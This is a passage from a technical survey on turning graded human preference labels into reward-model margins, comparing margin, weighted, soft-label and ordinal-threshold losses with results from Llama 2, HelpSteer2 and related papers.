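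Developers can divide each annotator's scores by that person's standard deviation, but this assumes that all annotators saw equally varied answers. If an annotator saw only very good and very bad answers, the division would shrink large margins that reflected real differences in quality.

*Using Natural Language Explanations to Rescale Human Judgments* (Wadhwa, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studied how annotators differ when rating AI answers. Eight crowdworkers judged how completely answers covered a news article, with five judging each answer. They rated each answer "complete", "missing minor", "missing major" or "missing all", and explained their choice in writing. In one case, annotators cited the same omission, that sherpas might not return to work, but disagreed on whether it was minor or major.

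The researchers had GPT-4 turn each label and explanation into a score from 0 to 100, following a rubric. For example, an answer lost between 5 and 30 points for missing minor details. Three experts applied the same rubric to 145 judgements by hand. GPT-4's scores differed from the experts' average by 8.1 points, compared with 10.1 for a fixed conversion of the labels to 100, 70, 30 and 0.

Most of that improvement came from changing the spacing of the categories. When Wadhwa and colleagues replaced each label with the average of GPT-4's scores for it, the error was 8.4. Those averages were 100, 78.6, 50.9 and 0, so the gap at the bottom was more than twice the gap at the top. However, the rubric largely determines this spacing, so the averages don't show how far apart the annotators thought the categories were.

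Rescaling did not make the annotators agree more. Their average pairwise rank correlation was 0.33 before and 0.32 after. Wadhwa and colleagues regard the remaining disagreement as genuine and wanted to preserve it. But the result is equally consistent with the method failing to remove differences in how annotators use the scale, since nobody knows how much they would agree if they all used it the same way.

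In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) cite this work to argue that annotators who agree on the better answer may still assign inconsistent scores. They propose asking annotators which of two preferences is stronger instead of asking for scores. Wadhwa and colleagues' annotators judged one answer at a time, so their data supports the claim about inconsistency more directly for single ratings than for graded pairs.

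### Best-worst scaling

Best-worst scaling is an older remedy that avoids the rating scale altogether. Annotators see a small set of items, usually four, and pick the best and the worst. With four items, the two picks settle five of the six pairs, leaving only the order of the middle two unknown. An item's score is the percentage of times annotators picked it as best minus the percentage of times they picked it as worst.

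Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, compared best-worst scaling with a nine-point rating scale. Crowdworkers judged how positive or negative 3,207 English words and short phrases were. Twenty workers rated each term from −4 to 4. For best-worst scaling, ten workers judged each of 6,414 sets of four terms, so each method used about 64,000 annotations.

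To measure reliability, they repeatedly split the annotations into random halves, scored the terms from each half and correlated the two rankings. The average correlation was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for the rating scale. Best-worst scaling needed about 30% as many annotations as the rating scale to reach 0.95. The gap was much larger for 83 positive phrases containing a negation, such as "nothing wrong", where the correlation was 0.79 for best-worst scaling and 0.17 for the rating scale. When workers rated a term a second time, they changed their rating in 37% of cases, by an average of 1.27 points.

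Four long AI answers can take several minutes to read, compared with a second for a short phrase, so the savings may not carry over to preference data. The correlations also measure only whether the ranking is repeatable. A term that workers always choose as best gets the maximum score whether it is narrowly or vastly ahead of its rivals, so best-worst scaling has the same difficulty with large differences that binary labels have.

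### More categories and sliders

Adding categories reduces the information lost within each one, but annotators' inconsistency limits the benefit. In Kiritchenko and Mohammad's data, ratings of the same term had a standard deviation of 0.81 points. Rounding to whole numbers adds an error with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{12}$, or 0.29. Variances add, so a slider that eliminated rounding would reduce the standard deviation only to $\sqrt{0.81^2-0.29^2}$, or about 0.76. The rest is disagreement between people, which a slider would not remove.

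*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested wider numerical ranges. Twelve graduate students scored 150 items from six benchmarks, including open-ended AI answers, on three scales. The reliability of the group's average score was 0.957 on the 0–5 scale, 0.941 on the 0–10 scale and 0.953 on the 0–100 scale, so a wider range brought no improvement. However, the students could use fractions on every scale, so the experiment tested the range of numbers, not the number of categories.

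Other evidence is mixed. Kaiser and Lepinteur asked people to rate their life satisfaction on both a discrete and a continuous scale, and got nearly identical regression results. But Wadhwa and colleagues cite earlier work on machine translation in which a continuous scale from 0 to 100 improved agreement.

The choice of scale also affects ratings from AI models, which some preference datasets use in place of human ones. Li and colleagues had six language models score the same items on all three ranges. The average agreement between a model's scores on different ranges was 0.95 for toxicity but only 0.74 for open-ended answers, where 1 is perfect agreement. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) also found that AI scores depend on the design of the scale, and it advises researchers to check their main findings on at least one other scale.

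A slider also has an end, so it can't distinguish between differences beyond that point. An extra category at the top can help more here than a hundred finer steps. For example, adding "vastly better" above a threshold of 6 would separate differences of 3.1 and 9, though not 9 and 12. Neither change ensures that equal steps on the scale represent equal improvements. Moving a slider from 90 to 100 may represent a much larger improvement than moving it from 40 to 50.

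### The case for ratings

Ratings are familiar, and as the number of answers grows, they require far fewer labels than comparing every pair. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), a study of the similarity between AI models' answers to open-ended questions, used 50 prompts with 15 answers each and collected 25 ratings per answer, or 18,750 in total. Fifteen answers form 105 pairs, so having 25 people compare every pair would have taken 131,250 labels.

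There is also evidence that the numbers people give reflect real differences in intensity. Kaiser and Lepinteur describe earlier research in which people's satisfaction with their job, housing or health predicted whether they later quit, and the relationship was nearly linear. There would be no reason to expect a nearly linear relationship if the numbers recorded only an order.

Graded labels can also measure large differences with far fewer judgements than binary ones. Measuring a true difference of 4 with a standard error of 0.2 takes about 1,400 binary labels. If the threshold for "much better" is 3 and the logistic noise is the same, annotators call the better answer "much better" 73% of the time. That rate is far enough from 100% that about 130 labels give the same precision. This reduction depends on knowing the threshold, which in practice developers have to estimate or set by hand.

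## Turning graded labels into margins with hand-set numbers

Developers need to convert graded labels from words to numbers to use them in a training loss, and the simplest way is to assign a number to each category by hand. Three loss functions use such numbers, but only one uses them to determine how large the margin should be.

### Three losses for graded labels

Let $d = r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)$ be the gap that the reward model currently puts between the chosen answer and the rejected one. The plain Bradley-Terry loss is $-\log\sigma(d)$. The three alternatives are

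$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} = -\log\sigma(d-m)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{weight}} = -w\log\sigma(d)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{soft}} = -t\log\sigma(d)-(1-t)\log\sigma(-d)$$

*Llama 2* uses a loss with a margin term $m$ that is larger for categories of stronger preference. Lambert describes the same loss for ratings, where the margin term is the difference between the two ratings. If the chosen answer is rated 5 and the rejected answer is rated 2, the margin term is 3.

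Wang and colleagues introduced the second loss in HelpSteer2-Preference. They multiply the loss by a weight $w$, which is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". This is like including a "much better" pair in the training data three times.

The third loss uses a soft label $t$, the target probability that the chosen answer wins. A binary label means $t=1$, which gives the plain loss. For the four categories in Llama 2, a developer might pick soft labels of 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65.

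The table shows how strongly each loss widens the gap, measured by the slope of the loss. A negative number means training narrows the gap.

| Current gap | Plain loss | Margin term of 3 | Weight of 3 | Soft label of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 2.64 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.05 | −0.03 |

At a gap of 1, the margin term and the weight have nearly the same effect, about three times that of the plain loss. At other gaps their effects differ. The weight matters most for pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order, where the margin term changes little. The margin term keeps pushing apart pairs that the model already separates correctly, which is where it matters most.

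### Only soft labels set a target

Training on a pair with soft label $t$ stops changing the gap $d$ when $\sigma(d)=t$, so the target gap is the log-odds of $t$. Soft labels of 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 give target gaps of 2.94, 1.73, 1.10 and 0.62. A reward model that reaches these targets has margins in the ratios the developer chose.

The other two losses have no such stopping point if a pair always gets the same label. The loss with a margin term of 3 keeps falling as the gap grows, even past 3. The margin term also doesn't guarantee that the gap reaches 3, because training may stop first or fitting other pairs may keep the gap smaller.

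The gaps these two losses produce therefore depend on how long training lasts. Suppose again that the model can set the gap for each pair independently, starting from zero, and that training lasts until a pair with the plain loss reaches a gap of 5. Solving for the other gaps gives the following values.

| Label | Number assigned | Gap with margin term | Gap with weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 1 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
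| Better | 2 | 7.0 | 5.7 |
| Much better | 3 | 8.0 | 6.1 |

The developer set the number for "much better" at three times the number for "slightly better", but the reward gap is only 1.3 times as large with the margin term and 1.2 times as large with the weight. Training ten times longer would add about 2.3 to every gap, bringing both ratios closer to 1.

If annotators disagree, all the losses have finite solutions, but the solutions differ. Suppose three annotators call answer A "significantly better" than answer B, and a fourth calls B "slightly better". The plain loss counts three votes against one, which gives a margin of $\log 3$, or 1.10. Weights of 3 and 1 turn this into nine votes against one and a margin of 2.20. Margin terms of 3 and 1 give a margin of 3.71. Soft labels of 0.95 and 0.75 give A an average target of 0.775 and a margin of 1.24. The largest of these margins is more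 than three times the smallest, although all four come from the same judgements.

A finite target can still be wrong, so the developer needs a reason to choose one soft label over another. Changing the soft label for the strongest category from 0.95 to 0.99 raises its target margin from 2.94 to 4.60. A "significantly better" pair then has 4.2 times the margin of a "slightly better" pair, instead of 2.7 times.

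### What would justify a soft label

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, propose an assumption that would supply the reason. They treat each category as a number $Z$ between 0 and 1, and assume that the labels are right on average:

$$\mathbb{E}[Z \mid x,y_1,y_2] = P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x).$$

The right-hand side is the share of the population that would prefer the first answer. They call the assumption "wisdom of the crowd", after a competition in which 787 people guessed the weight of an ox. Individual guesses could be far off, but the average was 1,197 pounds and the ox weighed 1,198.

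For example, suppose 80% of people would prefer the first answer, and the categories are "worse" (0), "same" (0.5) and "better" (1). The assumption holds if 40% of annotators answer "same" and 60% answer "better", because the average is then $0.4\times0.5+0.6\times1=0.8$. Individual annotators don't need to know the 80% figure.

Under this assumption, the expected loss is the same for binary and graded labels, so unlimited data of either kind would lead to the same reward model. Graded labels help because they vary less. In the example, the binary label has a variance of 0.16 and the three-level label 0.06. Estimating the margin with a standard error of 0.2 would take about 160 binary labels but only about 60 three-level ones.

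To encourage labels that fit the assumption, Liu and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer the answer. This makes the number meaningful, but annotators then have to predict what other people would choose, instead of rating how much better they find the answer themselves, as they would under the usual instructions.

A large majority can prefer one response while considering it only slightly better. Suppose two responses are identical except that one has a spelling mistake. Perhaps 98% of people would choose the correct spelling, and nearly all of them would call it only slightly better. The choice rate gives a margin of 3.89, while a soft label of 0.75 for "slightly better" gives 1.10. The smaller margin may well be closer to the true difference in value, but it contradicts the assumption that the labels average to the true choice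 share, because they average about 0.75 and the share is 0.98.

The assumption also conflicts with keeping targets finite. If the strongest category counts as 0.95, no average of labels can exceed 0.95, so the assumption fails for any pair on which 98% of people agree. Counting the strongest category as 1 removes this ceiling, but then a pair that always receives the strongest label has no finite target, just like a pair with unanimous binary labels.

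The experiments in the same paper measure how much soft labels help when the assumption is true. The training set had about 80,000 pairs with binary labels. The researchers used a strong reward model to calculate a choice probability for each pair, then drew binary, three-level and five-level labels at random so that their averages matched that probability. They trained two small reward models on each kind of label and tested them on RewardBench.

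| Label used in training | Accuracy, Llama 3.2 1B | Accuracy, Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the gain came from adding a single middle category. However, the labels satisfied the assumption by construction, so the results don't show whether human annotators' labels do. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, every model's accuracy was within about half a percentage point of its binary version's.

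In a second experiment, with 32,768 training pairs, Liu and colleagues tested the size of the margins more directly by measuring the average soft-label loss against the exact choice probabilities. Lower is better, and a model that gives every pair a 50% chance has a loss of 0.69. The Gemma model trained only on binary labels put 93.6% of held-out pairs in the right order, but its loss was 6.48 because many of its margins were far too extreme. When ties made up a quarter of the training pairs, the loss fell to 0.60 and accuracy rose to 94.7%. A tie is a soft label of 0.5, which pulls the margin towards zero, so even a few ties can limit margins that would otherwise keep growing.

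Developers who have ratings instead of graded pairs can calculate a separate soft label for each pair. Margin Matching Preference Optimization (2024) converts the quality gap between two answers into a target probability with the Bradley-Terry formula. For a quality gap $g$ and scale factor $\gamma$, the target is $\sigma(\gamma g)$ and the margin to be matched is $\gamma g$. With $\gamma=0.5$, a gap of two rating points gives a margin of 1, and a gap of four gives a margin of 2. The method therefore assumes that every rating point adds the same amount of value, which the evidence on uneven spacing gives reason to doubt.

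### What the margin term did for Llama 2

Meta tested two versions of the margin term on the helpfulness reward model for Llama 2. The small version used margins of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0 for the four preference categories, from strongest to weakest, and the large version used 3, 2, 1 and 0. The table gives the accuracy on held-out pairs from each category.

| Margin term | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better / unsure | Average |
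|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1% | 66.9% | 59.8% | 54.5% | 62.5% |
| Small | 80.4% | 67.3% | 60.4% | 55.0% | 63.0% |
| Large | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |

The largest improvement was 1.6 percentage points, on pairs with the strongest label. Tripling the margin term added only 0.3 points there and slightly reduced accuracy on near-ties. Meta held out 1,000 comparisons from each of 14 batches, so each average comes from at most 14,000 comparisons and has a standard error of at least 0.4 points. The half-point gain in average accuracy is barely larger than that, although testing all three models on the same pairs makes the comparison more reliable than the standard error suggests.

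The distribution of scores is better evidence than accuracy about the size of the margins. According to *Llama 2*, the margin term pushed answers towards extreme scores, which began to split into two groups, and the larger version of the term made this more pronounced. Meta's researchers took this as a reason to work on calibration, because reinforcement learning can be sensitive to changes in the reward distribution. One would also not expect two groups from a model that had learned four levels of preference, though the researchers looked at the scores of single answers, not at differences within pairs.

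### Comparing the losses on the same data

HelpSteer2-Preference allows a fairer comparison, because Wang and colleagues trained reward models from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct with the plain, margin and weighted losses on the same 6,766 pairs. In one set of runs, they trained the model directly on the preferences. In another, they first trained it to predict the helpfulness ratings in HelpSteer2.

| Loss | RewardBench accuracy, trained directly | RewardBench accuracy, trained on ratings first |
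|---|---|---|
| Plain | 91.5% | 92.7% |
| Margin term | 91.5% | 93.0% |
| Weight | 92.7% | 93.7% |

The weighted loss did best in both sets, beating the plain loss by 1.2 points in the first and 1.0 in the second. The margin term made no difference to the overall score in the first set, but it raised accuracy on safety prompts from 90.5% to 94.6% and lowered accuracy on reasoning prompts from 97.9% to 94.8%.

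Wang and colleagues suggest that the weighted loss uses the magnitude information most effectively, since it doesn't assume that the gap should be at least as large as the assigned number. The slopes in the first table suggest another explanation. The weighted loss concentrates training on pairs that the model has in the wrong order, which are the pairs it must correct to improve accuracy. If so, the result is useful for choosing between answers but shows little about the size of the margins.

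The advantage was also hard to detect in the language models themselves. Wang and colleagues used each loss in DPO and tested the resulting models on three benchmarks. On Arena Hard, a set of difficult user prompts, the plain, margin and weighted versions scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9, with 95% confidence intervals of almost 3 points in each direction. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares answers with those of a reference model, they scored 40.4, 41.1 and 41.0, with standard errors of about 1.7.

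The model trained only to predict helpfulness ratings reached 93.0% on RewardBench, about as good as the best model trained on preferences. Its predictions usually stay within the 0-to-4 scale, so subtracting two of them gives a margin in rating points. Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed range. The best Bradley-Terry model, which used the weighted loss and a further adjustment to its parameters, gave RewardBench answers scores from −33.5 to 2.7.

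All these results depend on heavily cleaned labels. For each pair, Wang and colleagues took the three most similar judgements, averaged them and rounded the result. They discarded the 10% of pairs on which those judgements were too far apart and the 22% whose rounded average was zero. This raised agreement from 0.49 to 0.88, on a measure that penalises large disagreements more than small ones and equals 1 for perfect agreement. The cleaning makes each grade more reliable, but it also removes many of the pairs on which people disagreed, and so loses evidence of small reward differences.

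### Why no standard practice has formed

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta dropped the margin term because of "diminishing improvements after data scaling". This fits the small gains in the Llama 2 experiment, since extra information in each label helps less when there is more data.

The grades were still useful for choosing which pairs to train on. Meta filtered out pairs with similar answers and, according to Liu and colleagues, kept only those labelled "significantly better" or "better", treating the two categories the same. The filter may have made the margin term less useful. With the numbers from Llama 2's large version, the remaining pairs would all have had a margin term of 2 or 3, so the term would have distinguished much less between them.

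Lambert writes in the September 2026 edition of his book that using preference magnitude has improved training in some cases but has not become standard practice. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls the margin term "a common extension", but its formula gives every pair the same $m$. A constant margin changes how training treats well-separated pairs but contains no information about which preferences are stronger. Both the margin term and the weighted loss have since served as baselines for methods that learn the category boundaries or compare preferences with each other.

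*Skywork-Reward* (2024) compared loss functions for a series of reward models and found that the Bradley-Terry loss worked best overall. This is weak evidence against using grades, because the preference dataset released with those models has only binary labels. Such labels don't record how strongly people preferred one response over the other, so a developer would have to get the numbers for any of the three losses from somewhere else.

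### Margins supplied by a model

Graded labels can come from another AI model. Qin, Feng and Yang (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*, asked GPT-4 to sort pairs from a human preference dataset into Llama 2's four categories and trained a reward model with the corresponding margin terms. Accuracy rose from 64.3% to 65.6% on pairs that GPT-4 had graded and from 60.8% to 61.7% on the dataset's own test set.

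Their main method needs no grades. For each batch of training pairs, it calculates the average gap between the reward model's scores for chosen and rejected answers. Pairs with smaller gaps than this get the average as their margin term, and the rest get the plain loss. If the average is 1.2, a pair with a gap of 0.5 gets a margin term of 1.2, which raises the size of the loss gradient with respect to its gap from 0.38 to 0.67.

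This method is almost the reverse of Llama 2's, which gave near-ties a margin term of zero. Here, the extra margin goes to the pairs that the model separates least, including any true near-ties. The margin term also depends on which other pairs are in the batch, and it grows as training widens the average gap. It may help the model learn the right order, but it doesn't estimate how strongly anyone prefers an answer.

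The accuracy gains varied greatly with model size. On the same dataset, the method raised accuracy from 58.9% to 65.2% for a model with 410 million parameters, but only from 71.7% to 72.0% for one with 7 billion. Qin and colleagues note that the benefit may level off in larger models.

APLOT, a later method, also sets its margin terms during training. It combines the reward model's predicted score differences with the similarity in meaning between answers, and uses the result to focus training on harder pairs. Here too, a large margin term may mean that a pair is difficult for the model, not that people strongly prefer one answer.

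Feng, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *LEGEND*, derive margins from the internal representations of a language model. They first collect harmful and harmless answers to a set of harmful questions. For each question, they subtract the model's representation of the harmful answer from its representation of the harmless one. The average of these differences, scaled to length one, gives a direction $v$ that is meant to represent safety. The margin for a new pair is

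$$\mu = \big(h(x,y_c)-h(x,y_r)\big)^{\top} v,$$

where $h$ is the model's representation of the prompt and answer. It measures how far the two answers are apart along the safety direction.

Feng and colleagues sort these continuous margins into ten bins with equal numbers of pairs and use the values 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1 as margin terms. They argue that the representations are not perfectly linear, so small differences between margins are mostly noise. In their tests on Safe-RLHF, a dataset of safety preferences, binning raised accuracy by at least 1.4 percentage points over the continuous values. Binning also rescales the margins to between 0.1 and 1, so part of the gain could come from the change of scale rather than from removing noise.

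Equal-sized bins preserve only the approximate order of the margins. The method starts with a real-valued measurement but ends with ten ordered categories and hand-set numbers, so it loses the same information that a graded scale does.

The binned margins improved the reward models by an average of 2.1 points on one safety dataset and 2.3 on the other. Feng and colleagues found no significant difference between using binned margins and averaging the score gaps from three separately trained reward models. But the results depended on which language model the representations came from. For a reward model with 2.8 billion parameters, margins from Llama 2 7B raised accuracy from 58.1% to 63.5%, while margins from the larger Llama 2 13B raised it only to 58.8%.

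If both models measured preference strength well, changing the model should have mattered less. The margins may still correlate with human judgements of strength, since language models learn from text in which people express how serious things are. Establishing this requires human evidence about strength, which accuracy on binary labels doesn't provide. Averaging margins from an ensemble of reward models trained on the same binary labels can reduce random error, but it adds no human judgement of how much better one answer is than another.

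## Learning the boundaries between rating categories

Developers who set category numbers by hand have to guess how much better an answer must be before annotators call it "much better". Afsharrad and colleagues instead estimate the boundaries between categories from the labels, using ordinal regression, a standard technique for data in ordered categories. The reward model predicts the difference in reward between two answers, and a set of thresholds turns that difference into a probability for each category. Training adjusts the reward model and the thresholds together.

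### From a reward difference to category probabilities

Let $d$ be the reward difference between two answers, and let category $z$ lie between a lower threshold $\ell_z$ and an upper threshold $u_z$. The ordered-logit model gives the category the probability

$$P(z \mid d) = \sigma(u_z - d) - \sigma(\ell_z - d).$$

The lowest category has $\ell_z=-\infty$ and the highest has $u_z=+\infty$. The table applies the formula to a difference of 2, with thresholds at $\pm 0.5$, $\pm 1.5$ and $\pm 3$.

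| Label | Interval | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | Above 3 | 27% |
| Better | 1.5 to 3 | 35% |
| Slightly better | 0.5 to 1.5 | 20% |
| Tie | −0.5 to 0.5 | 11% |
| Any label favouring the other answer | Below −0.5 | 8% |

The loss is $-\log P(z\mid d)$ for the label the annotator gave. It is 1.04 if the label is "better" and 5.0 if the label is "much worse", which has a probability of less than 1%.

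With a single threshold at zero, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model. *Statistical inference for pairwise comparison models* (2024) lists Bradley-Terry, Thurstone's model and an extension that allows ties as special cases of the same family. Statisticians used these models for graded comparisons long before RLHF, as the review *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) shows. The new step is to train the thresholds alongside a reward model built on a language model.

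If a pair always gets the same label, the loss is lowest at a finite difference $d$ for every category except the two at the ends. For "better", that difference is 2.25, the midpoint of the category's interval. For "much better", the loss is $-\log\sigma(d-3)$, which is the Bradley-Terry loss with a margin term of 3. It keeps falling as the difference grows, as Llama 2's loss does, but here the margin of 3 is learned from the labels.

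### The all-threshold loss

Afsharrad and colleagues also test a loss that doesn't require a probability for each category. It treats every threshold as a separate yes-or-no question about whether the difference is above it, and adds up the penalties:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AT}} = \sum_{\zeta_k \le \ell_z} -\log\sigma(d-\zeta_k) \;+\; \sum_{\zeta_k \ge u_z} -\log\sigma(\zeta_k-d).$$

Here $\zeta_k$ runs over all the thresholds. If the difference is 2 and the label is "better", the difference should be above five thresholds and below one, and the penalties add up to 1.10. If the label is "much worse", the same difference is on the wrong side of five thresholds and the loss is 14.1, compared with 5.0 for the ordered logit. The all-threshold loss thus penalizes large mistakes much more heavily. For a pair that always gets the label "better", it also gives a fitted difference of about 2.6, instead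 of the ordered logit's 2.25, because more thresholds push the difference up than down.

The paper's formula has an indexing error that gives "slightly better" the same loss as a tie. The version above uses the intervals from the ordered-logit formula. If the training code contains the same error, the benchmark results for this loss understate how well it works.

### Where the numerical scale comes from

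The ordered logit assumes the same logistic noise in annotators' judgements as the Bradley-Terry model. The size of that noise is the unit of measurement, so a threshold of 3 is three times that size. Doubling the noise, the thresholds and all the reward differences would leave every category probability unchanged, so the labels don't determine the absolute size of any of them.

If annotators are less consistent about poems than about code, binary labels put the two on different scales. If the noise is twice as large for poems, a true difference of 2 between two poems gives a choice rate of 73%, which the Bradley-Terry model converts to a margin of 1. Graded labels reduce this problem if annotators use the same thresholds for poems and code. With many graded labels and the thresholds from the table, the best-fitting difference between the poems is about 1.8, because the labels are more scattered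 but still centre on roughly the right part of the scale.

The assumed shape of the noise also affects the spacing of the boundaries. Bond and Lang showed for happiness surveys that a stretched scale can fit the same labels equally well. Chains of comparisons could rule out most such stretches, but they need at least three answers per prompt, and HelpSteer2 has only two. The assumption of logistic noise and whatever the reward model generalises between prompts therefore determine the spacing.

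### Why thresholds can grow without limit

Suppose the reward difference for every training pair falls inside the interval for its label. Theorem 3.1 shows that multiplying all rewards and thresholds by the same factor greater than 1 lowers the loss, which approaches zero as the factor grows. For example, if the thresholds for "better" are 1.5 and 3, the model gives that label a probability of 35% for a pair with a reward difference of 2. Doubling all three numbers raises the probability to 61%, and multiplying them by ten raises it to 99%.

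This happens because the scale is set relative to the noise in the labels, and a model that fits every label perfectly leaves no noise to measure. Conflicting labels for the same pair would prevent this, because no model could fit them all. But Wang and colleagues combined the three closest judgements of each pair in HelpSteer2-Preference into one label, which removes most of the disagreement before training.

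Afsharrad and colleagues add a penalty of $\lambda\sum_k \zeta_k^2$ to keep the thresholds small, which also helps to set the scale. For one pair labelled as a tie, with equal scores for the two answers and thresholds at $\pm\zeta$, the penalised loss is lowest at $\zeta=1.4$ when $\lambda=0.1$ and at $\zeta=0.5$ when $\lambda=1$. In their search, the best values of $\lambda$ ranged from 0.1 to 5, depending on the model and dataset.

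Scaling every threshold by the same factor would be harmless, but a squared penalty may scale them by different factors. It pulls hardest on the outer thresholds, which also grew most without a penalty. The ratio between the boundaries of "slightly better" and "much better" may therefore depend partly on $\lambda$.

The penalty also can't set a finite target for the end categories, because even with the threshold fixed at 3, the loss on a "much better" pair keeps falling as the gap grows. Reward values did settle in the penalised runs, with training averages of roughly 0 to 2 for chosen answers and −2 to −4 for rejected ones. The penalty doesn't apply to the rewards, so other constraints probably contributed, such as the limited length of training and the need to fit many pairs with the same parameters.

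With $\lambda = 0.1$, the thresholds stayed nearly constant for long periods of training and then jumped, and the reward predictions became less reliable during each jump. Afsharrad and colleagues excluded checkpoints from these jumps. A developer who stopped training at an arbitrary step could get thresholds that were about to change.

### When symmetric thresholds make sense

The worked example places the boundary for "much better" at 3 and the boundary for "much worse" at −3. By Theorem 3.2, the boundaries in an ordered logit must be symmetric about zero if swapping the two answers reverses the probabilities of the labels.

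The proof starts at the ends of the scale. At a difference of $d$, the probability of "much better" is $\sigma(d-\zeta_3)$. At a difference of $-d$, the probability of "much worse" is $\sigma(d+\zeta_{-3})$. These probabilities are equal for every $d$ only if $\zeta_{-3}=-\zeta_3$. The same argument then applies to the next pair of thresholds, and so on towards the middle.

Afsharrad and colleagues suggest that annotators might be more cautious about strongly endorsing a response than about strongly criticising one. This is unlikely to have much effect on the HelpSteer scales, because every option rates one response as better than the other. Any asymmetry there is more likely to come from the order in which annotators see the responses.

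HelpSteer2-Preference shows a small lean of this kind, with annotators preferring the second response in 41.6% of cases and the first in 36.5%. Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have written more of the second responses, or that annotators may favour what they read last. Only a reading-order effect would make the thresholds asymmetric. If the second responses are better on average, more pairs have a positive difference, but the same thresholds apply in both directions.

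A single constant can also account for a reading-order effect, without a separate threshold for every category. *Tractable Ridge Regression for Paired Comparisons* (2024) describes the usual solution, which is to add the constant to the difference, as sports statisticians do for home advantage. A pull of 0.2 towards the second answer moves the boundaries for preferring it from 0.5, 1.5 and 3 to 0.3, 1.3 and 2.8, and moves the opposite boundaries to −0.7, −1.7 and −3.2. The constant adds one parameter, whereas freeing all the thresholds on a seven-level scale adds three.

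### Benchmark results

Afsharrad and colleagues trained reward models from Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Zephyr 7B on two datasets, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe HelpSteer3 as more than 40,000 pairs covering general questions, science, code and languages other than English. Afsharrad and colleagues tested each model on RewardBench and on RM-Bench, a harder benchmark with similar categories, for a total of 12 settings.

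The table shows the published accuracies for each benchmark, averaged over the six settings. The three hand-set losses are the margin, weighted and soft-label losses from the previous section.

| Method | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered logit, symmetric thresholds | 78.5% | 63.8% |
| Ordered logit, free thresholds | 75.1% | 60.1% |
| All-threshold loss | 75.3% | 60.7% |
| Margin term | 75.4% | 62.8% |
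| Weight | 76.8% | 62.0% |
| Soft label | 73.8% | 59.9% |

The symmetric version had the highest average on both benchmarks and the best score in 7 of the 12 settings, but its advantage was uneven. On RewardBench, it beat the best hand-set loss by 4.1 points with Llama trained on HelpSteer2, and lost to it by 3.9 points with Zephyr on the same data. Averaged over all 12 settings, its lead over whichever hand-set loss did best was only 0.2 points. This comparison favours the hand-set losses, since a developer wouldn't know in advance which one would do best, but it shows that learned thresholds don't reliably improve accuracy over a well-chosen set of numbers.

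Every result comes from a single random seed, so the differences between methods are harder to distinguish from random variation between runs. A later test in the same paper, in which the researchers altered some of the training labels, gives a rough idea of how large that variation is. RewardBench averages in that test ranged from 80.8% to 84.6%, with no consistent relation to how many labels had changed. Most of the gaps between methods are no larger than this 3.8-point range.

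Models with free thresholds did worse than models with symmetric ones in 10 of the 12 settings. Afsharrad and colleagues take this as evidence that human preferences are symmetric. A model with free thresholds can learn symmetric ones if the data support them, so its worse results may also be due to its extra parameters and less stable training.

### Fitting thresholds afterwards

Developers could also fit the thresholds after training a reward model with any loss, which would be useful for an existing model. Afsharrad and colleagues tried this with the three hand-set losses. They froze each trained model, fitted thresholds to its reward differences on the training pairs, and predicted the category of 448 new pairs from HelpSteer2.

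| Method | Exact category | Within one category | Average error, in categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds trained jointly | 29.7% | 72.5% | 1.06 |
| Margin term, fitted afterwards | 16.1% | 48.7% | 2.18 |
| Soft label, fitted afterwards | 12.9% | 47.8% | 1.73 |
| Weight, fitted afterwards | 10.9% | 37.1% | 2.67 |

Joint training clearly did better than fitting the thresholds afterwards. About 22% of HelpSteer2's pairs have an overall label of zero and another 33% are one step away, so always predicting zero would be exactly right about 22% of the time and within one category about 55% of the time. All three models with thresholds fitted afterwards did worse than this baseline. The jointly trained model beat it by about 8 percentage points on exact accuracy and 17 points on accuracy within one category.

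These poor results suggest a problem with how the researchers fitted the thresholds. The models had already trained for five epochs (full passes through the data) on the same pairs, so their reward differences on those pairs were probably wider and more accurate than on new ones. With the margin term, accuracy within one category was 77.8% on the training pairs and 48.7% on the test pairs. The experiment shows that thresholds fitted on training pairs transfer poorly. Fitting them on held-out pairs would be a fairer test of whether an existing reward model can be given useful thresholds.

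### What shifted labels show about category names

In one robustness test, Afsharrad and colleagues moved 25%, 50%, 75% and then 100% of the training labels one level up or down at random. With every label shifted, the RewardBench average was 84.6%, compared with 84.3% for the original labels. On RM-Bench it was 64.7%, compared with 65.4%.

Replacing labels with completely random ones reduced accuracy much more. RewardBench accuracy fell to 80.4% with a quarter of the labels replaced, 75.7% with half and 53.2% with all of them, which is close to guessing.

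The shift did little harm because it never reversed a preference. A "slightly better" label became either "better" or a tie, and only ties changed to favour one answer. Upward and downward moves were equally common, so they tended to cancel out across similar pairs. The benchmarks measure only which answer gets the higher score, and the shifted labels still contain plenty of information about that.

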